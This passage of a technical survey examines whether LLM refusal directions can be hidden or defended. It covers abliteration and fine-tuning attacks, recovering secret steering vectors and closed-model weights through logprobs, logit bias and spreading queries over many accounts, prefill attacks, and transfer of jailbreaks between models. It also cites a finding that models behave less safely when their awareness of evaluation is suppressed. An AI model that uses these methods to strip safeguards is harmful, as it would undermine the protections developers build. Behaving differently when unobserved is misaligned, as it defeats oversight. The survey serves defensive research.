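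Reducing separability was responsible for only part of INSEP's advantage. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, the composite score was 0.471 for the undefended model, 0.878 with the full method, and 0.705 without the term that lowers separability. So more than half the improvement remained when the model was trained mainly to preserve its refusals and its ordinary answers.

The comparison doesn't include the two training methods described next or DDO, which came out in September 2026, after Brugere and colleagues had run their evaluation. No experiment here directly tests whether INSEP is better than any of these.

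### Training refusal to survive ablation

A developer can also leave the direction exposed and train the model not to depend on it. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models refuse in short, similar phrases, so they trained models to give longer refusals. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, the retrained model describes email spoofing in general terms, then declines to help and explains why.

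The training set had 4,289 harmful prompts with refusals of this kind and 5,711 ordinary prompts with answers. Abu Shairah and colleagues then measured candidate directions on each retrained model, at every layer and several token positions, and removed the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. The models still refused most harmful prompts:

| Model | Refusals after ablation, standard training | Refusals after ablation, longer refusals |
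|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because the attacker measured the direction on the defended model and chose the most effective candidate. The attack also did more damage than usual. Llama 2's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. Before any attack, the retraining had lowered each model's score on that test by only about one percentage point.

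However, according to Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the three models are small, and the paper's only attack was ablating one direction. The judge also counted any safe answer as a refusal, so a model could pass by describing the topic in general terms without ever declining.

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed, makes the model practice recovering from ablation. During training, it removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens:

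h′ = h − Q·M·(r̂·h)r̂

Q is 1 for randomly selected layers and 0 for the rest, and M is 1 for randomly selected tokens and 0 for the rest. An activation loses its refusal component only when both are 1. If each has a probability of one half, for example, this happens a quarter of the time. The model must still refuse, so it has to learn to rebuild the signal from whatever remains. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch to a refusal.

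Xie and colleagues report that this training reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, which included removing the refusal direction. But they trained against a single direction they had measured beforehand. They tried updating it as the model changed and found the new estimates too unstable. Brugere and colleagues object that robustness gained this way is tied to the direction used in training. If training only moves refusal to another direction, an attacker can measure that one instead.

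Evidence is mixed on ReFAT, a similar method that also removes the refusal direction during training but measures it again every few steps. In experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of standard attacks on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 4.4%, but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, models with ReFAT had higher average harm than undefended ones. The two groups used different models and attacks, and Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT themselves instead of using a released version, so the conflict may come from how they applied it. Still, the mixed results suggest that success in one set of experiments may not carry over to other models.

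### Fine-tuning the defended model

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison but tested it on a small scale with Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the model's harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defense. The other defenses scored between 0.705 and 0.790, and four of them did worse than no defense. Under the most effective abliteration attack on the same model, the harm score was 0.146 with INSEP and 0.832 without a defense.

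The protection against abliteration therefore almost disappeared once the attacker trained the model. This was a short test on one small model, and it didn't include DDO, DeepRefusal or training on longer refusals. Muhamed et al. and Xie et al. both exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider. But as with abliteration, one person can fine-tune a model and publish the result for everyone else.

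## Can a secret direction be recovered by querying the model?

The defenses in the previous section have to withstand attackers who have the weights. An operator can avoid that problem by keeping the entire model on its own servers, or just a steering vector that it adds to a public model. An attacker must then work from the model's outputs.

How much an attacker can learn from the model's outputs depends mainly on what they already have. An attacker with the base model is missing only the vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and researchers have recovered such a vector in the laboratory. The problem is much harder without any weights, and as far as published research shows, nobody has recovered a refusal direction from a closed commercial model.

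### A secret vector on a public model

The experiment by Chen and colleagues, which the first section used to compare levels of access, is the closest test of the first situation. They used two open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, whose activations each have 3,584 numbers. For each model, they used 50 question-and-answer pairs per animal to train vectors that made it favor a particular animal, such as cats. They added the vector to every token's residual stream in all but the first two and last two layers. The steered model then wrote sequences of numbers, and neither the prompts nor the outputs mentioned animals.

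The learner was an unsteered copy of the same model, with a vector of zeros in the same layers. Training changed only this vector. In one version of the experiment, the copy was trained to predict the tokens that the steered model had sampled, and in the other, to match the steered model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Training on full probabilities recovered the secret direction almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while training on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. Yet the first training step was nearly the same in both versions and matched the secret direction poorly, and the results diverged only as training continued.

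### Why sampled text reveals less

A model's predictions about number sequences respond strongly when activations shift in some directions and hardly at all when they shift in others. The Fisher matrix F measures this sensitivity. For a small vector v, the average change in the next-token probabilities is about

½ vᵀFv

on a standard measure called KL divergence. F also splits the space into perpendicular directions, each with its own sensitivity λ. A shift of length a along one of them changes the predictions by about ½λa². An attacker with the base weights can estimate F from the unsteered model, without knowing the secret.

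The learner's first step points toward Fv, not v. Suppose v is (1, 1) and the sensitivities along the two directions are 1 and 0.01. Then Fv is (1, 0.01), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with v. With more sequences, the learner could estimate Fv more precisely, but Fv would still point in a different direction from v.

Further steps gradually correct this. After k steps of size η, the learner has recovered the following share of the component along a direction with sensitivity λ:

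1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

With η = 0.5, the learner in the example recovers 99.9% of the first component in ten steps but only 5% of the second. After 1,000 steps, it has recovered more than 99% of both. Chen and colleagues observed the same order when they trained on full probabilities from 500 sequences. After 10,000 steps, they had recovered 99% in the most sensitive group of directions and 77% in the least sensitive.

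Sampled tokens add random errors, and correcting the distortion makes those errors larger. With N tokens, the error in the signal along a direction has a variance (the square of its typical size) of about λ/N. The signal is λ times the component the learner wants, so the learner in effect divides by λ. That divides the variance by λ²:

(λ/N) / λ² = 1/(Nλ)

With N = 10,000 tokens, the variance along a direction with λ = 1 is 1/10,000, so the typical error is 0.01. Along a direction with λ = 0.01, the variance is 1/100 and the typical error is 0.1. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take a million tokens.

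These sensitivities are illustrative, but errors of this size would matter. Chen and colleagues limited the Qwen vectors to a length of 0.5. A vector of that length spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions would have components of only about 0.008, smaller than either error.

The formula also explains why extra training on the same text eventually increases the learner's error. With 500 sequences from the Qwen model that favored cats, the error was lowest after 100 updates. By 1,000 updates it had reached 2.76, on a scale where guessing that there is no vector scores 1. With each doubling of the data, the lowest error came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates. More text therefore lets the learner recover less sensitive directions before noise starts to raise the error.

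Repeatedly sampling answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well for recovering the vector as using more prompts, because the main difficulty was random error in the answers. An operator therefore can't protect a vector by limiting the variety of questions users ask.

### How much would an attacker gain?

Chen and colleagues gave the learner advantages that an attacker might lack. Besides the base weights and full probabilities, it had a list of the layers that contained the vector, and the vector was the same in all of them. Commercial interfaces reveal the scores of at most 20 or so tokens. Scores for the top 20 tokens might be nearly as useful as the full probabilities when those tokens account for almost all the probability, but the experiment didn't test this.

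The vectors were also small, and the analysis treats their effects as approximately linear. An operator's refusal vector might be larger, which would make its effects easier to see but the approximation less accurate. The results for animal preferences don't show how easily someone could recover a refusal vector either. Number sequences have nothing to do with animals, but an attacker could choose prompts that a refusal vector affects more directly. That would plausibly make recovery easier, though nobody has tested it here.

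An operator could make the attack harder by adding the vector only some of the time. CounterSteer, for example, changes only the activations of text that a tool returns, so an attacker would learn little about its vector by asking ordinary questions.

Even perfect recovery of the operator's vector would give an attacker who has the public base model only a replica of the protected service, on which they could practice attacks in private. They don't need the vector to get an unprotected copy, because they can already run the base model without it. They may also be able to build the replica without any queries, by computing the vector from a published recipe.

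### Secret weights and unknown coordinates

If the weights are also secret, it isn't clear what recovering a direction would mean, because a direction is a list of numbers that have meaning only in a particular model's coordinates.

Suppose a model's final activation is (3, 1), and it computes a token's score by taking the dot product with the weights (2, 1), which gives 7. If we rotate everything by 90 degrees, so that any pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a), the activation becomes (−1, 3) and the weights become (−1, 2), but the score is still 1 + 6 = 7. A refusal direction of (1, 0) in the first model becomes (0, 1) in the second. These directions have a cosine similarity of zero but serve the same function in their respective models, and nobody can distinguish the two models by querying them.

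Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this ambiguity exists in all the common transformer designs. For a model whose activations have h numbers, it leaves about h²/2 numbers that an outsider can't work out from any amount of output. With h = 4,096, that is about 8.4 million numbers.

But the ambiguity gives little protection. An attacker who reconstructed an equivalent model could measure its refusal direction in the usual way and ablate it. The numbers in that direction would differ from the operator's, but the direction would be just as useful. A closed model's protection comes from the difficulty of reconstructing its inner layers.

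### Do many vectors have the same effect?

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that even someone who can read and change the activations at one layer can't identify a unique steering vector from the model's outputs, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

The argument starts from a linear approximation. For small shifts, steering with v changes the model's scores by about Jv, where the matrix J gives the effect of each entry of the activation on each token's score. If there is a vector n with Jn = 0, adding it to v changes nothing:

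J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

For example, if the scores depend only on the first two numbers of a three-number activation, steering with (2, 1, 0) has the same effect as steering with (2, 1, 5). In Chen and colleagues' formula, a direction that doesn't affect the scores has λ = 0, so the error 1/(Nλ) is infinite however much text the attacker collects.

This reasoning is sound if a model has such invisible directions. To show that real models do, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B toward five traits, including formality and politeness. They added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors and used automatic classifiers to score the resulting text. The average scores usually differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally treat as negligible.

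However, the models' next-token scores changed a lot. On Qwen, steering toward formality moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector had a larger effect than the steering vector (118.2 compared with 113.1). An invisible direction would have had no effect on the scores, so anyone who could see them could tell these vectors apart, even though the classifiers could not.

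Venkatesh and Kurapath report that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacement is a bigger change. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activations √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so we would expect a gap of about 29% even if every direction affected the scores equally. On Qwen, the gap was 27% to 33%.

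The classifier results may mean only that the steering was weak. In one comparison on Llama, two sentiment vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the measured sentiment much. If both had steered strongly, they should have pushed sentiment in different directions.

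The paper's estimate that most of the activation space is invisible comes from the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. Those 200 activations can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most of the space would look empty by this method whatever the model was like. The paper notes that these apparently empty directions were not checked against the ones that J ignores.

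Chen and colleagues recovered a vector from a related Qwen model almost exactly, which is also evidence against the broad claim. It isn't decisive, because the vector started at zero and was trained through its effects on outputs, so it probably contained little that doesn't affect them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support a narrower conclusion, that different vectors can produce similar behavior by a coarse measure. The same was true of refusal in the third section, where every direction in a concept cone worked. This doesn't help an operator who relies on secrecy, because an attacker who finds an equivalent vector doesn't need the original.

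### What researchers recovered from closed models in 2024

The best-known attacks on closed models' weights recovered part of the last layer. This layer multiplies the final activation, which has h numbers, by a matrix W to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, but each prompt's scores are a combination of the same h patterns. If someone collects the full scores for many prompts, they will find h independent sets, and every other set will be a combination of those. Counting the independent sets gives h, and the sets themselves determine W up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

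Carlini and colleagues tested this on OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had activations of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and recovered their last layers for $4 and $12. They also found the activation sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these sizes and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers didn't try to recover the full last layers of these versions, which would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000.

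At about the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used a similar method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores and estimated that the activation size was at most 4,600 to 4,650. Since errors would inflate this estimate and developers traditionally use powers of two, they guessed that the true size was 4,096.

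These attacks were the first to extract exact information about a commercial language model's weights, but they did not come close to recovering the refusal direction. They revealed nothing about the earlier layers, where models process a request and where ablation and steering have most of their effect. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

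The last layer could still help an attacker targeting a public model with a secret vector. Finlayson and colleagues found that the set of possible outputs works as a signature, precise enough to distinguish consecutive saved versions of a small model in training. They suggest using it to catch companies that secretly serve someone else's open model, even behind a hidden prompt. A vector added in earlier layers would leave W unchanged, so it shouldn't hide the signature either. An attacker with enough scores could then identify the base model, which Chen and colleagues' method requires. A little fine-tuning of the last layer would probably prevent this.

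### What log-probabilities reveal about internal activations

Log-probabilities also carry information about individual activations. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed that the log-probabilities of slightly more than h tokens are enough to recover the final activation, up to an unknown linear transformation A. They trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from a series of these activations. It recovered 51% of test prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

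In principle, an outsider could use the same information to estimate a difference in means for a closed model's last layer. They would get Ar instead of r, and they couldn't recover r because A is unknown. They would also learn little from the estimate. The final activation determines the next token, so the estimate would mostly show that refusal words become more likely after harmful requests, which anyone can already see from the text.

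In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that even a small number of scores can reveal more than the answer does. They asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object and trained probes on the scores for the first word of the reply. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as blurring of the image. With more scores, the probes could also identify the object's size and material when the question hadn't mentioned them, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

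By analogy, log-probabilities might show that a model has detected a harmful request even when it answers. But a probe trained on log-probabilities learns how they relate to some property of the input. It doesn't give the direction that represents that property inside the model, and it can't change that direction.

### Limiting access to log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but has since withdrawn them from newer models. When a user asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intentional. In another thread, *Were Logprobs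 disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that the feature had worked on preview versions of two of these models until the day of the post.

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less uniform. Its current documentation, *Create chat completion*, still describes them but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every option. According to a post in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since the first one, o1-preview. However, a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes getting them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that many leading models' interfaces reveal the top 20 scores, but this is evidently becoming less true of the newest models. The companies may have made these changes for reasons other than security.

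Withholding log-probabilities makes the 2024 attacks more expensive but doesn't stop them by itself. Those attacks also relied on logit bias, an option that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker can vary the bias, watch which token scores highest, and work out scores that the interface doesn't show. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, getting the information needed to describe the output layer would cost $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. Carlini and colleagues found more efficient methods, but their best one without log-probabilities still needed about 15 times as many queries per score as their best one with them.

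Removing the logit bias option is more effective, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without logit bias. But removing it also hurts legitimate customers, who use it to block unwanted words, for example. OpenAI's documentation still lists the option, again with the warning that support varies by model.

An attacker who sees only text can estimate token probabilities by asking the same question many times, but this works well only for common tokens. After 10,000 samples, the estimate for a token with a probability of one half has a typical error of 0.005, while a token with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Withholding scores therefore limits the attacker to the conditions of the sampled-text version of Chen and colleagues' experiment, where recovery was much worse.

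### Limiting queries

Limiting queries reduces N, the amount of data an attacker can collect, in the error term 1/(Nλ). The typical error is the square root of this term, so cutting the attacker's data by a factor of 100 makes the error ten times larger. Query limits give the most protection to the parts of a vector that affect outputs least, but an attacker may also need those parts least.

Such limits are hard to enforce. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so the operator would have to track queries across all its users, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. They also note that attackers have often evaded systems meant to detect suspicious query patterns.

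It is also plausible that an attacker could make a large number of queries. Carlini and colleagues used up to tens of millions of queries per model in their attacks, although they had permission. American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training its own models on the outputs of theirs. Distillation copies a model's behavior without locating any direction inside it, but if the accusation is accurate, a well-funded company was able to collect a large amount of text from closed models despite the operators' restrictions.

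An operator that adds its own steering vector can also change that vector regularly. Only outputs produced with the current vector count toward N, so each change would force an attacker to start collecting outputs again. This works only if the new vector differs substantially from the old one, which is doubtful for the reasons given in the second section.

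## Does the direction help an attacker who can only send text?

Suppose an attacker obtains a closed model's refusal direction r̂, perhaps through a leak, but doesn't have the weights. As earlier sections explained, they can't ablate the direction or steer along it. They also can't check how strongly a prompt expresses it, because computing the dot product h·r̂ requires the activation h.

The direction might still help an attacker who can only send text if some prompt could put the model into the state that steering produces, or if the attacker could study a different model in place of the closed one.

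### Why almost no prompt matches a steered state

The theorem by Mishra and colleagues from the first section concerns exact matches between prompted and steered states. Their argument starts from the fact that there are finitely many prompts, since each is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and has a maximum length. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space, and nearly all of the space is empty.

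Steering moves one of these points by r. Landing exactly on another point would be a coincidence, but r comes from the same weights as the points themselves, so the coincidence has to be ruled out. For two prompts x and x′, let g be the squared distance between the ordinary activation of x′ and the steered activation of x, as a function of the weights W:

g(W) = ‖h(x′; W) − [h(x; W) + r(W)]‖²

A match means that g(W) = 0. Transformers built from the usual smooth functions are real-analytic in their weights, meaning that a Taylor series describes them exactly around any point. Sums and averages of such functions are also real-analytic, so g is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have no chance of hitting. Finding one setting of the weights where g isn't zero, even an unrealistic one, is enough to rule out the first case.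 Mishra and colleagues construct such a setting for every pair of prompts.

A model with a single weight w shows how this works. Suppose prompts A, B and C produce the activations w, w² and w³, and let r = w³ − w². Steering A gives w + w³ − w². This equals B's activation only if

w³ − 2w² + w = w(w − 1)² = 0

so w must be 0 or 1. Matching C's activation also requires w to be 0 or 1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely be neither. Steering B, however, always lands on C, because r is the difference between them. The theorem excludes this trivial case by requiring at least two prompts in each of the contrasting sets.

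To cover trained weights as well as random ones, the proof relies on an earlier result that ordinary training from a random start doesn't create such coincidences. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector designed to force a match at one token. Even then, the steered and unsteered activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share an activation. Counting alone therefore can't rule out a match on a real machine, though finding one would be a separate problem. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding.

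### Searching for a matching prompt

They also looked for matches in three small models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

In one test, a program tried to recover prompts from the activations they produced. At each position, it tried every token in the vocabulary, looking for one that gave the right activation. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers had it choose the nearest token anyway, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, and the model responded to the result as it would without steering. So steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to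 those of any other prompt of the same length.

In a second test with longer prompts, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. The prompt had produced behavior similar to steering through a different internal process.

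Both tests could cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and larger models may behave differently. The results were similar, though, for a version of the Llama model whose weights were compressed to 4 bits, which rounds them severely.

### An attacker doesn't need an exact match

Even if no prompt can exactly reproduce the steered activations, one that came close would have nearly the same effect. The theorem doesn't bound how close a prompt can get, and Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work.

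The attacker also would not have to get close to the ablated activation in every dimension. In the three-number example from the first section, ablating r̂ from the harmful activation (5, 3, 2) gives (1, −1, 0). If a prompt produced (1, −2, 2) instead, the activation would be √5, or about 2.2, away from that result, but its component along r̂ would also be zero. Arditi and colleagues found in one small model that an adversarial prompt can weaken the expression of the refusal direction in this way.

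Mishra and colleagues' own results show how little the exact state matters. They compared steering with a simple attack that makes the answer open as though the model had already agreed. They used 572 harmful requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which probably overstates the harm. Four of their seven models show the pattern:

| Model | No attack | Attack on the answer's opening | Steering |
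|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardened | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

On most of the ordinary models, the simple attack worked almost as well as steering. It requires no knowledge of a direction, so keeping the direction secret would not have stopped it. However, the attack requires control over how an answer begins, which not every service gives users.

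The hardened model was trained with latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations so that it learns to behave safely anyway. It resisted the simple attack completely but still failed under steering. This supports Mishra and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a successful white-box attack doesn't by itself show that a model is vulnerable to prompts. The objection about near matches doesn't affect that conclusion, which is about what a steering experiment can prove. Some other prompt might still defeat the hardened model, but showing that would require finding one.

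Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which steering a Claude model's activations to suppress its awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behavior, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. The experiment doesn't show that a customer could get the same result by sending text.

### Carrying a direction from one model to another

An attacker who can't look inside the target can still measure a refusal direction in an open model, but that direction won't be usable in the target unchanged. As the previous section explained, two networks can behave identically while representing everything in rotated coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses such pairs to explain why only some attacks transfer. An attack on the input works equally well on both networks because they compute the same function, but an attack on one network's internal representations will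 typically fail on the other. The paper found the same contrast in image classifiers, where noise optimized on the raw image transferred but noise optimized on internal representations did not.

One can try to translate between the two sets of coordinates. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) did this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, between transformers (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and state-space models (Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba). State-space models have no attention and carry information forward in a state that they update with each token.

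For each pair, Bosco and Srinivasan ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts and fitted a matrix M that turns the source model's activations into the target's. They multiplied the source's refusal direction by M and removed the result from the target's activations. The table shows how often the target then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests:

| Source → target | No change | Target's own direction removed | Mapped direction removed | Mapped random direction removed |
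|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The mapped direction worked in every case, and sometimes worked better than the target's own direction. On Mistral, removing the mapped direction raised the share of unsafe answers to 60%. The random control gave 27%, almost the same as making no change.

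That comparison depends on how one builds the control. The map tends to send even random directions partway toward the target's refusal direction, with cosine similarities of up to 0.515, so Bosco and Srinivasan removed this component from the random direction before testing it. Without that step, the effect on Mistral had not looked specific to refusal. The 60% and 27% figures therefore show that the useful part of the mapped direction lies along Mistral's own refusal direction, but not how much of that part came from Falcon-Mamba and how much from the map.

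A little algebra suggests that the map contributes a great deal. Write h_s and h_t for the source's and target's activations, and r_s and r_t for their differences in means. If M fits well, then M·h_s(x) ≈ h_t(x) for each prompt x. Averaging over the harmful prompts, doing the same for the harmless ones and subtracting gives

M·r_s ≈ r_t

A good map therefore has to turn the source's difference in means into the target's, regardless of how similar the two models are. Fitting the map requires the target's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and anyone who has those could compute r_t directly.

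Bosco and Srinivasan also tried a stricter map that can only rotate the space. A direction rotated from Llama into Falcon-Mamba raised unsafe answers to 44%, compared with 9% for the control, and the answers stayed coherent. The evidence was weaker on RWKV-6, another design without attention, where the rate was 54.7% with the rotated direction and 32.3% with the control. The same algebra applies to a rotation that fits well, so these results don't settle how much the models share.

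Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers fitted the rotation without any prompts from one category of harm, then used a probe from the source model to detect that category in the target model. The probe did nearly as well as one trained on the target itself. In the hardest category, it scored 0.75 and the target's own probe scored 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the models represent harm in similar ways.

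The similarity hardly helps an attacker who can only send text. Without a map, the source's direction was almost unrelated to the target's, with a cosine similarity of 0.01. Fitting the map requires reading the target's activations, and removing the direction requires changing them. Bosco and Srinivasan say an attacker with black-box access would have nothing the method needs.

An attacker with the target's weights gains little either, because they can measure its direction in the usual way. Mapping did help when labeled prompts from the target were scarce. A mapped direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from the same few labels. But harmful and harmless prompts are easy to write, so attackers rarely face that shortage.

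### Carrying text instead

An attacker can develop a prompt on an open model, with full access to its activations, and then send it unchanged to a closed one. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how well such prompts transfer to closed models.

Wertheizer and colleagues measured transfer among about 20 open models, using automatically optimized attack texts. To compare the models' internal representations, they used a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, take its activations on the same set of prompts, subtract their average, and make a table K of the dot products between every pair. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

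CKA = sum(K₁ × K₂) / √(sum(K₁ × K₁) · sum(K₂ × K₂))

Here × multiplies matching entries, and "sum" adds the results. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change their dot products, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have a CKA of 1, even though their refusal directions may look unrelated.

Within families of related models, transfer was more successful between models with higher CKA on harmful prompts. The rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.91 after the researchers excluded one unusual model and 0.78 before. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have somewhat less transfer. The evidence that similarity matters therefore comes from closely related models, many of which are fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

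The target model's resistance mattered more than its similarity to the source model. At least 60% of the attacks from each source model succeeded against one fine-tuned version of Mistral, while at most 1% from any source model succeeded against Llama 3. An attacker who finds a close relative of a well-defended model may still fail.

### Making a model less like its surrogates

Wertheizer and colleagues developed *AnchorRep* to block transfer by changing a model's internal geometry. The defense trains a small set of added weights to lower the CKA between the model and a fixed "anchor" model (a Qwen model, in the case of Mistral 7B) on harmful prompts. The training objective also moves the model's representations of harmful prompts toward its own refusal direction and keeps its responses to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no examples of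 attacks.

The researchers then sent each defended model 2,000 attack texts, 100 from each of 20 source models. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from about 36% to 1.1%. The other four models started below 3% and ended at about 1% or less, so most of the evidence for a large effect comes from Mistral. With a second collection of harmful requests, Mistral's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, but a Qwen model's rose from 5.4% to 6.4%.

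Instead of refusing, the defended models sometimes gave fluent answers with nothing usable in them, such as a description of an invented mind-reading device. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand and didn't count these answers.

Moving away from the anchor may not be what blocks the attacks. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed this repulsion from the objective, no transferred attack succeeded on Mistral, although its CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts was 0.58 instead of 0.28. But the model then refused about 55% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 26% with the full method and 22% for the original model. So repulsion seems to improve the defense's usability more than its security. The method also made attacks less successful when a model's anchor was an undefended copy of itself, which again suggests that distance from other models isn't essential.

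*AnchorRep* did not stop attackers who had the defended weights. Wertheizer and colleagues tried five kinds of attack directly on each of the five defended models. Success rates fell in 21 of the 25 cases and rose in none, but some remained high. An attack that reworded requests worked 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50% before the defense. Another, which altered the input's numerical form instead of its text, worked 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

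### How much does a similar public model give away?

The value of keeping a private model's refusal direction secret depends largely on how closely the model is related to a public one. Secrecy is worth little if the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public model. As the fourth section explained, the operator can't count on keeping the new model's direction secret. An attacker can also develop attack texts on the public model, since attacks transfer most predictably between models in the same family.

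A model trained from scratch with no published relatives is better protected. Similarity did not help predict transfer between families, and nobody can map a direction into such a model without reading its activations. Protection is less certain when a developer sells closed models and also publishes open ones, because similar training methods and data might make the open models good surrogates. These transfer experiments don't show how large that risk is, because all their targets were open models.

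An operator can make a public model less useful as a surrogate by adding a defense to its own copy and keeping the modified weights private. The 2,000 texts included 100 developed on Mistral itself, apparently before the researchers added the defense. By the automatic count, these 100 succeeded 77 times on the original model and only 3 times on the defended one. The protection would be weaker against someone who had the modified weights, so the operator would need to guard them. Hiding the refusal direction would add little, because an attacker can test a text on a surrogate by reading its answers, without knowing any direction.

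## What happened when researchers gave attackers the secret vector?

Russinovich tested how much CounterSteer, the defense against planted instructions described in the first section, depends on secrecy. Some simulated attackers received the exact vector, some rebuilt it from the published recipe, and others never had it.

CounterSteer's direction concerns obeying instructions embedded in retrieved text, so the results may not carry over to refusal directions. Someone who wants answers to harmful questions can download an open model and ablate refusal in their own copy. But an attacker who plants instructions wants to control another person's agent, which may have access to that person's email or money. Having an unprotected private copy of the model doesn't give the attacker control of someone else's agent, so CounterSteer can still be useful when the weights are public.

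### Subtracting the tendency to obey

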